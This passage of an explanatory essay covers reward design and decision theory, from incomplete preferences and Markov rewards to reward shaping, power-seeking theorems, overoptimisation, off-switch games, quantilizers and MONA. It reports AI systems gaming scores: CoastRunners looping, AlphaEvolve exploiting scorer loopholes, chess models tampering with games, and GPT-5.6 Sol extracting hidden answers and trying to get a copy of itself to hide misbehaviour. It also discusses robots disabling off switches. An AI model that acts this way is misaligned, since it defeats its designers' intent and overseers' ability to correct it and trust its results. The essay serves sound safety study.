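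The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four ways to understand such cases. One career may be better, although the person can't tell which. "Better" may be too vague to settle the question. The careers may be impossible to compare, or they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The first view is consistent with completeness, because the person is only uncertain and can assign probabilities to the possible answers.

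Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses get completeness automatically, because the person eventually has to choose. But taking the army job doesn't show that the person judged it better. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring less. An agent may leave some comparisons open, as long as it could fill them in without violating the other conditions.

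Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what remains of the theory when preferences are incomplete. If the agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Several quite different functions can satisfy this, so theorists often represent the agent by the whole set. (In 1964, Aumann published a correction, because one of the theorems needed stronger assumptions.) Two functions are enough for the careers:

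| Career | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Army with a raise | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Priesthood | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both functions score the raise favourably, but they differ on the priesthood. A planner could calculate both scores for every state, but it would need another rule to choose a move. That rule might allow any option that is best under at least one function. Aumann suggested a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another beats it under every function.

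Either rule can leave someone worse off after several choices. A person with the better-paid army job may swap it for the priesthood, then swap the priesthood for the army job without the raise. Either rule permits each swap, but the person ends up with a job that both functions score lower than the original. Remembering the job they gave up would let them refuse the second swap.

Continuity fails if some harm is so bad that no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of it. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10, however small the risk. The usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though a car might kill them. If crossing carried a one-in-100-million risk of death, a utility function would fit their choice only if it rated death as less than about 100 million times as bad as $10 is good.

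If death scores minus infinity, every plan with any chance of death has an expected score of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk scores the same as certain death.

Another option is to use two numbers and compare the second only when the first is tied. If the first is the chance of survival, the agent prefers the smaller risk of death, as it should. But it will also give up any amount of money or pleasure for the slightest gain in safety.

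A very large finite value, such as Shannon's 200 points for the king, rules out a guaranteed loss of the king but not a small risk of losing it. A program that averaged Shannon's scores over chance events would accept a one-in-300 risk of losing the king to win a pawn, because the risk lowers the average score by 200/300, or about 0.67 points, and the pawn adds 1.

### The reward hypothesis

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a single number to each outcome, and an outcome can be a whole course of events. Reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards from individual steps. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of a leading textbook on it, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that people can think of every goal and purpose as maximising the expected total of such a reward.

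Researchers usually also want each reward to depend only on the current state and action, which makes it a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot plants the front flower bed and then the back one, each in red or white. The owner wants one bed of each colour and doesn't mind which is which. The reward is *a* for red in front, *b* for white in front, *c* for red at the back and *d* for white at the back.

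| Front | Back | Total reward | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | White | a + d | Yes |
| White | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| White | White | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable plan scored higher than both unacceptable plans, the first sum would be larger than the second. They are equal, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. Giving less weight to the second reward doesn't help, because that multiplies c and d by the same factor.

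The same problem arises on a grid if the task is to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is. A reward that makes all four directions equally good from every square also makes changing direction as good as keeping to one.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less similar. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

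The designer also needs to know which environment the agent will operate in. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals do have a Markov reward. They start from preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth. Take any two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The fifth condition requires that

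u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on the step but not on A or B. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the utility of the rest, possibly with less weight.

An earlier step can therefore reduce or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't change which one is better. The owner's preference about the flower beds does change this way, since white is better at the back when the front is red, and red is better at the back when the front is white.

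Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that Markov rewards can't express three types of task: tasks with several separate objectives, tasks that involve avoiding risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the same three types.

The two papers are mathematically compatible, and they differ mainly over whether a preference that breaks the conditions still counts as a goal the hypothesis should cover. Bowling and colleagues discuss tasks with a limit, such as maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above zero. A taxi that should save as much fuel as possible but may be late on at most 10% of trips has a task of this kind.

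| Route | Late | Fuel saved | Late, if mixed half and half with C | Fuel saved, if mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 5 | 5% | 2.5 |
| B | 20% | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Route B breaks the limit on its own, so A is better. But if a coin toss sends the taxi along C half the time, using B for the other half stays within the limit and saves more fuel than using A. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function ranks the routes and their mixtures this way. Yet limits like this are common in contracts and regulations, and it would be odd to say that a company with such a limit has no goal. A designer can replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each late trip, but that changes the goal.

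### Goals that depend on what happened earlier

Suppose a house-sitter promises the owner that nobody else will stay in the house, but a friend stays for two nights and leaves no trace. The owner comes home to the same house as if the sitter had kept the promise, so a score for the final state of the house is the same either way.

A penalty for letting a friend stay would give the two weeks different scores. But it would also penalize a sitter who had made no promise and whose owner didn't mind guests. The sitters in the two cases can act the same way and leave the house in the same state, and only an earlier conversation makes one of them wrong.

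Adding the relevant history to the state fixes this. For the sitter, one yes-or-no entry recording whether she or he has made the promise is enough. For the robot gardener, the state must record the colour in the front bed. A reward of 1 for planting the other colour at the back, and 0 for everything else, then gives both acceptable plans 1 and both unacceptable plans 0. The state in Go already includes the earlier positions needed to apply the repetition rule.

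Some attitudes to risk require the same change to the state. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance results are equally likely and the agent judges a strategy by its average total minus three times the variance, a measure of how spread out the totals are. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, which gives 0.75. If it takes the 1 only after receiving a 0, its total is always 1, which gives 1. The better choice depends on the first result, so the state has to include it.

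If rewards can depend on the whole history, they can express any goal that meets the original four conditions. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. Adding up these rewards cancels every term except the utilities of the full history and the empty one. Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial. To write such rewards, a designer would already need to know the utility of every possible history, and an agent would generally need to remember its whole history to calculate them.

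Putting the whole history into the state also makes learning and search much harder. If a Go program treated every history as a separate state, it could no longer assume that two routes to the same board have the same value. It would have to learn this from examples or search both routes.

Recording only the important facts requires fewer states, but twenty independent yes-or-no entries can still multiply the number of states by about a million. The designer must also know which facts matter. If the state leaves out the promise, more training can't teach a program to recognize the weeks when letting the friend stay was wrong.

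### Intermediate rewards that keep the best plan

Even a suitable reward may come too late to help much in training. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can change which plan is best. In Go, a bonus for every captured stone could have this effect.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never does this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state any number at all. On a move from state s to state s′, the program receives an additional

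γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels. If the task ends in s₂ and the designer gives finished tasks a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every plan that starts from s₀.

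Suppose a program can earn 10 on its second step by going through state A, or 8 by going through state B. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer wrongly believes B is better and chooses potentials of 2 for the start, 1 for A and 6 for B.

| Route | Total without shaping | First step with shaping | Second step with shaping | Total with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7 |
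| B | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 3.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.2 |

B looks much better after one step, but the program loses the early bonus on the second. Both totals fall by 2, so A is still ahead by 1.8. If the designer had given 4 points for reaching B without taking them back later, B's total would have been 11.2, and the program would have learned to take the worse route.

The cancellation also means that a program gains no extra reward by going in circles, because without discounting, the extra rewards around a loop add up to zero. Ordinary bonuses don't have to cancel this way, and a program trained on a boat-racing game circled to collect them instead of finishing the race. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lacked the potential form.

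*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except the positive linear changes familiar from utility theory, can make a worse plan look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to make other changes safely, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

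When a program receives a reward at every step, even adding a constant to each reward can change which method scores best. AlphaTensor receives −1 for each multiplication. Adding 1 to each of these rewards would make them all 0, and a short method would no longer score higher than a long one.

The most useful potential is the value of each state under the best plan. In the example, that is 9 for the start, 10 for A and 8 for B. The reward for the first step is then 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 if it leads to A and 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8 if it leads to B, so the program can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer rarely knows these values, but can build a rough potential from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed.

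Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A bad potential can therefore slow learning, just as bad initial estimates can, but it doesn't change which plan is best.

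## When a planner finds what the score left out

AlphaGo's outcome score leaves out nearly everything people care about. This does no harm, because AlphaGo can't plan to affect any of it. Its only actions are placing a stone and passing, and its simulator contains only positions, so it can't plan to distract Lee Sedol, borrow a second computer or guard the power switch. A move may still unsettle an opponent, as one of KataGo's unsettled Shin Jin-seo, but the program can't choose it for that reason.

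More search wouldn't change this, because even a search of ten million visits examines only positions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives two reasons why AlphaGo can't get its +1 by tampering with the code that awards it. An artificial barrier separates the program from its surroundings, and the program isn't very intelligent. He imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++, that tries to explain where its opponent's moves come from. It works out that it runs on a computer, uses patterns of stones to communicate with the people outside, and persuades them to set its reward permanently to +1.

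This would require AlphaGo++ to form hypotheses about things beyond the board and choose moves to test them. AlphaGo's training only improves its judgement of moves and positions.

### From safe groups to power switches

AlphaGo pursues aims that are not part of its outcome score. The rules award nothing for a group with two eyes or for influence over the centre. But positions with these features lead to more wins, so the value network scores them higher and the search favours moves that lead to them. These aims are *instrumental*, meaning that a planner pursues them only for what they lead to. AlphaGo will give up a ten-stone group if doing so raises its chance of winning from 60% to 70%.

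Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot with a wider range of actions would acquire less welcome instrumental aims. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argues that a coffee-fetching robot needs no survival instinct to try to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee once it has stopped working.

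The argument depends on five premises:

- The system chooses actions by their predicted effect on a score.
- Some of its actions affect how long it keeps running or what resources it has.
- Its simulator predicts those effects.
- Running longer or having more resources raises the expected score.
- The score contains no cost that outweighs this gain.

AlphaGo meets the first premise but not the second or third. A phone's route planner influences real traffic, but it can only output routes, so it doesn't meet the second either.

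When a system meets the first three conditions, the answer depends on how much it gains and loses. Suppose the coffee robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, loses 0.001 for each minute it takes, and has a 2% chance of being switched off on the way. Disabling the switch first raises its expected score by about 0.02. That outweighs the time lost if disabling the switch takes five minutes, which loses 0.005, but not if it takes half an hour, which loses 0.03.

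A designer could add a large penalty for disabling the switch, but the robot might then lock the door to the room instead. Russell compares adding such a penalty to writing tax law, where a clever taxpayer looks for a legal way to get the same result. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, doubts that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly once systems leave artificial settings such as the simulated Go board.

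### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Each goal is a reward function R that gives every state a number. V* is the total discounted reward under the best plan for that goal, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

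Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is already switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, its power is 2/3. With ten states to choose from, it is 10/11.

The main theorems concern which actions are best for most goals. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four. With 1,000 alternatives to being off, it is best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

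Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments with cycles and chance events, mainly for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. They apply these results to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

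"Most" here means most of the possible reward assignments, all weighted equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to write. The same weighting also implies that an agent usually won't settle in any particular spot in a room. Being switched off differs from being in such a spot because the agent can't leave that state to reach a better one.

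The theorems also assume an optimal policy, full knowledge of the state and a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the first assumption. It covers many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the prediction to trained systems insofar as they optimise their training reward. Researchers dispute whether trained systems do this, and Turner himself later argued against assuming it.

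Some critics think that fears of power-seeking machines come from picturing machines as people. The theorems don't assume human instincts, which partly answers this objection. Others reject the idea that a system's goal must override everything else. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post critical of Omohundro, reads him as claiming that for such systems the goal always justifies the means. That would follow only if the score gave no weight to harm done by the means, which is the fifth premise.

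The mathematics supports the claim that a capable planner would probably protect its own operation if it had a wide range of actions, planned far ahead and pursued a carelessly written score. It doesn't show that any particular system fits this description. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

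There is much more direct evidence of *score gaming*, which means reaching a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The boat-racing program is the classic example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that a high score would require finishing the race.

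The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. It played very well by that measure, and unlike KataGo's misjudged rings, this behavior wasn't an error in estimating the result.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that such cases are hard to rule out. Its theorem covers policies that may choose their actions with any probabilities. If two reward functions rank these policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy raises one total and lowers the other. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss or the chance that training will find such a change. The difference between the functions may also be harmless if the system can use only a limited set of policies.

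### Pushing a learned score too far

Many tasks for language models have no score that a programmer could write. Companies therefore train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Training a language model to score highly on it should improve the answers as long as the scores stay accurate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation for a learned score goes on too long. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score and checked how the large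 model scored those answers.

They optimised the answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Simple formulas fit the large model's score R:

R = d × (α − β × d), for best-of-n sampling

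R = d × (α − β × log d), for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are positive constants, and d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, R peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, R is back to 0, so the answers are no better than before optimisation. d grows slowly with n, from about 2.4 for a thousand answers to 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to a thousand answers, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

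Ordinary noise doesn't explain why the true score falls. If the learned score were the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, and the noise varied as much as the true score, choosing answers with higher learned scores would still raise the true score by half as much on average. Either the noise has some other form, or optimisation leads to unusual answers that the small model systematically overrates, much as the route planner chose routes through hedges.

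Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights reached its peak at almost the same distance from its original answers as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing that distance worked much like stopping the training early, and gave no better result at a given distance.

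The experiment's "true" score came from another network of the same family, so it doesn't show exactly when people would notice a decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by the language model GPT-4. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't solve the problem. In its review of this research, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data.

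### Loopholes in programs and tests

Score gaming also happens when the score is an explicit program and its designers know exactly what they want. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and modify programs that construct mathematical objects. A scoring program evaluates each object, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best attempts. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that four mathematicians applied it to 67 problems, where it matched most of the best known constructions and improved on several.

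*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in the researchers' scoring programs. Suppose, for example, that a problem asks for points with many equal distances between them, and the scoring program treats distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth, to allow for rounding. Points crowded into an even smaller space would all pass, although the arrangement solves nothing. A mathematician can spot this and fix the program, but only after checking an answer that had a perfect score.

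In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a strong program, and some of them interfered with the game instead of winning by legal moves. The goal was much like AlphaGo's, but the models could also act on the computer running the game. The instruction to "win" was arguably ambiguous, and the models may have treated the computer as part of the puzzle. If so, the score still left something out, because the people who gave the instruction took legal play for granted.

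*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies and found that score gaming persists. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and longer reasoning both increased it substantially. Standard countermeasures applied during use reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In most of the tests at least one model rarely exploited the loophole, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. Without access to the companies' training data, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned to exploit loopholes in training or whether this style of reasoning leads to it anyway.

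Score gaming can also make it hard to measure what a system can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

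| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

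METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to detect, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. A later model that cheats less often in tests might be better behaved or just better at hiding its cheating. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment can help a model score well, as a safe group can help a player win in Go, but METR's summary doesn't establish why the model attempted it.

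These cases are strong evidence that optimisation finds gaps in a score, but much weaker evidence for Omohundro's conclusion. The boat stayed in its lagoon, and AlphaEvolve's loopholes improved its score without giving it more resources or any protection from being switched off.

### A planner that is unsure of its score

One proposed remedy is to make the planner uncertain about what people want, so it has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot and a person. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the plan's value to the person, but only the person knows that value.

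Suppose the robot assigns its plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore gains from keeping the switch working.

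The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it knows that the plan is worth 10, waiting adds nothing. Waiting can even be worse than acting if the person sometimes makes the wrong choice. If that happens with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 46%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should wait only if e is below about 2%.

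*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the choice depends on just five statistics, and it calls the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

A planner that is uncertain about people's preferences also needs evidence of those preferences from human behaviour. Russell points out that a planner with no way to learn more can average all the possible scores into one and maximise that, just like a planner with a fixed score. But human behaviour is hard to interpret. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine could gradually influence people to prefer things that are easier to provide.

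A planner of this kind is also slower and less independent, because it must wait for people to judge its plans. The benefit depends on people judging those plans well, which is hardest when the planner can predict consequences that they can't.

### Choosing from the top few percent

Another remedy leaves the score imperfect and limits how hard the system optimises it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) announces such a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. She was concerned about a system that maximises its stock market profits without regard for whether it causes a crash.

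A quantilizer starts from a policy that people consider reasonably safe, such as one that imitates human traders. It ranks the possible actions by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of what the original policy would do, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original policy. With q = 1%, that limit is 100 times, so if the original policy would cause a crash once in a million trades, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000.

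This guarantee holds however wrong the score is, but it limits good actions as well as bad ones. The policy trained on human games gave AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% that used this policy would have played it with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The guarantee also weakens when the limit is applied to each choice separately. After two choices, a sequence of actions can be 10,000 times as likely as under the original policy, so the designer has to apply the limit to whole plans.

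Gao and colleagues' experiment gives some support for limiting optimisation. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before. In their tests, a moderate n gave better answers than a very large one. But they could find the best n only because they had the large model's scores. Without such scores, a designer has to guess q or pay for enough human judgements to find a good value.

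### Approving one step at a time

Some score gaming takes several steps. Suppose a programming assistant writes tests for its code, then writes the code, and gets a reward if the code passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the reward to the test-writing step, so the assistant can learn to write tests that miss its mistakes.

*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a training method that breaks this link. It optimises each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Writing weak tests then gets no reward from the code that later passes them, and a careful overseer would mark it down. The system can still learn steps whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer recognises their value.

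*MONA* presents this as a trade-off. Multi-step schemes become less likely, but a system can still game the score within a single step, which the paper describes as easier to address. The approval is also a score, so a system could learn to take steps that only look useful. Overseeing every step takes a lot of work. A trained model could do it instead, but its approval would have the weaknesses of a learned score.

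An overseer's mistakes matter more in MONA than in potential-based reward shaping. In the earlier example with routes A and B, the later rewards cancelled the designer's mistaken preference for B. MONA leaves those later rewards out when it trains the first step, so the system would take B and end up with 7.2 instead of 9. MONA can also keep a system from learning good moves that its overseer doesn't yet understand. A Go program trained on the approval of the commentators who doubted move 37 would have been unlikely to play it.
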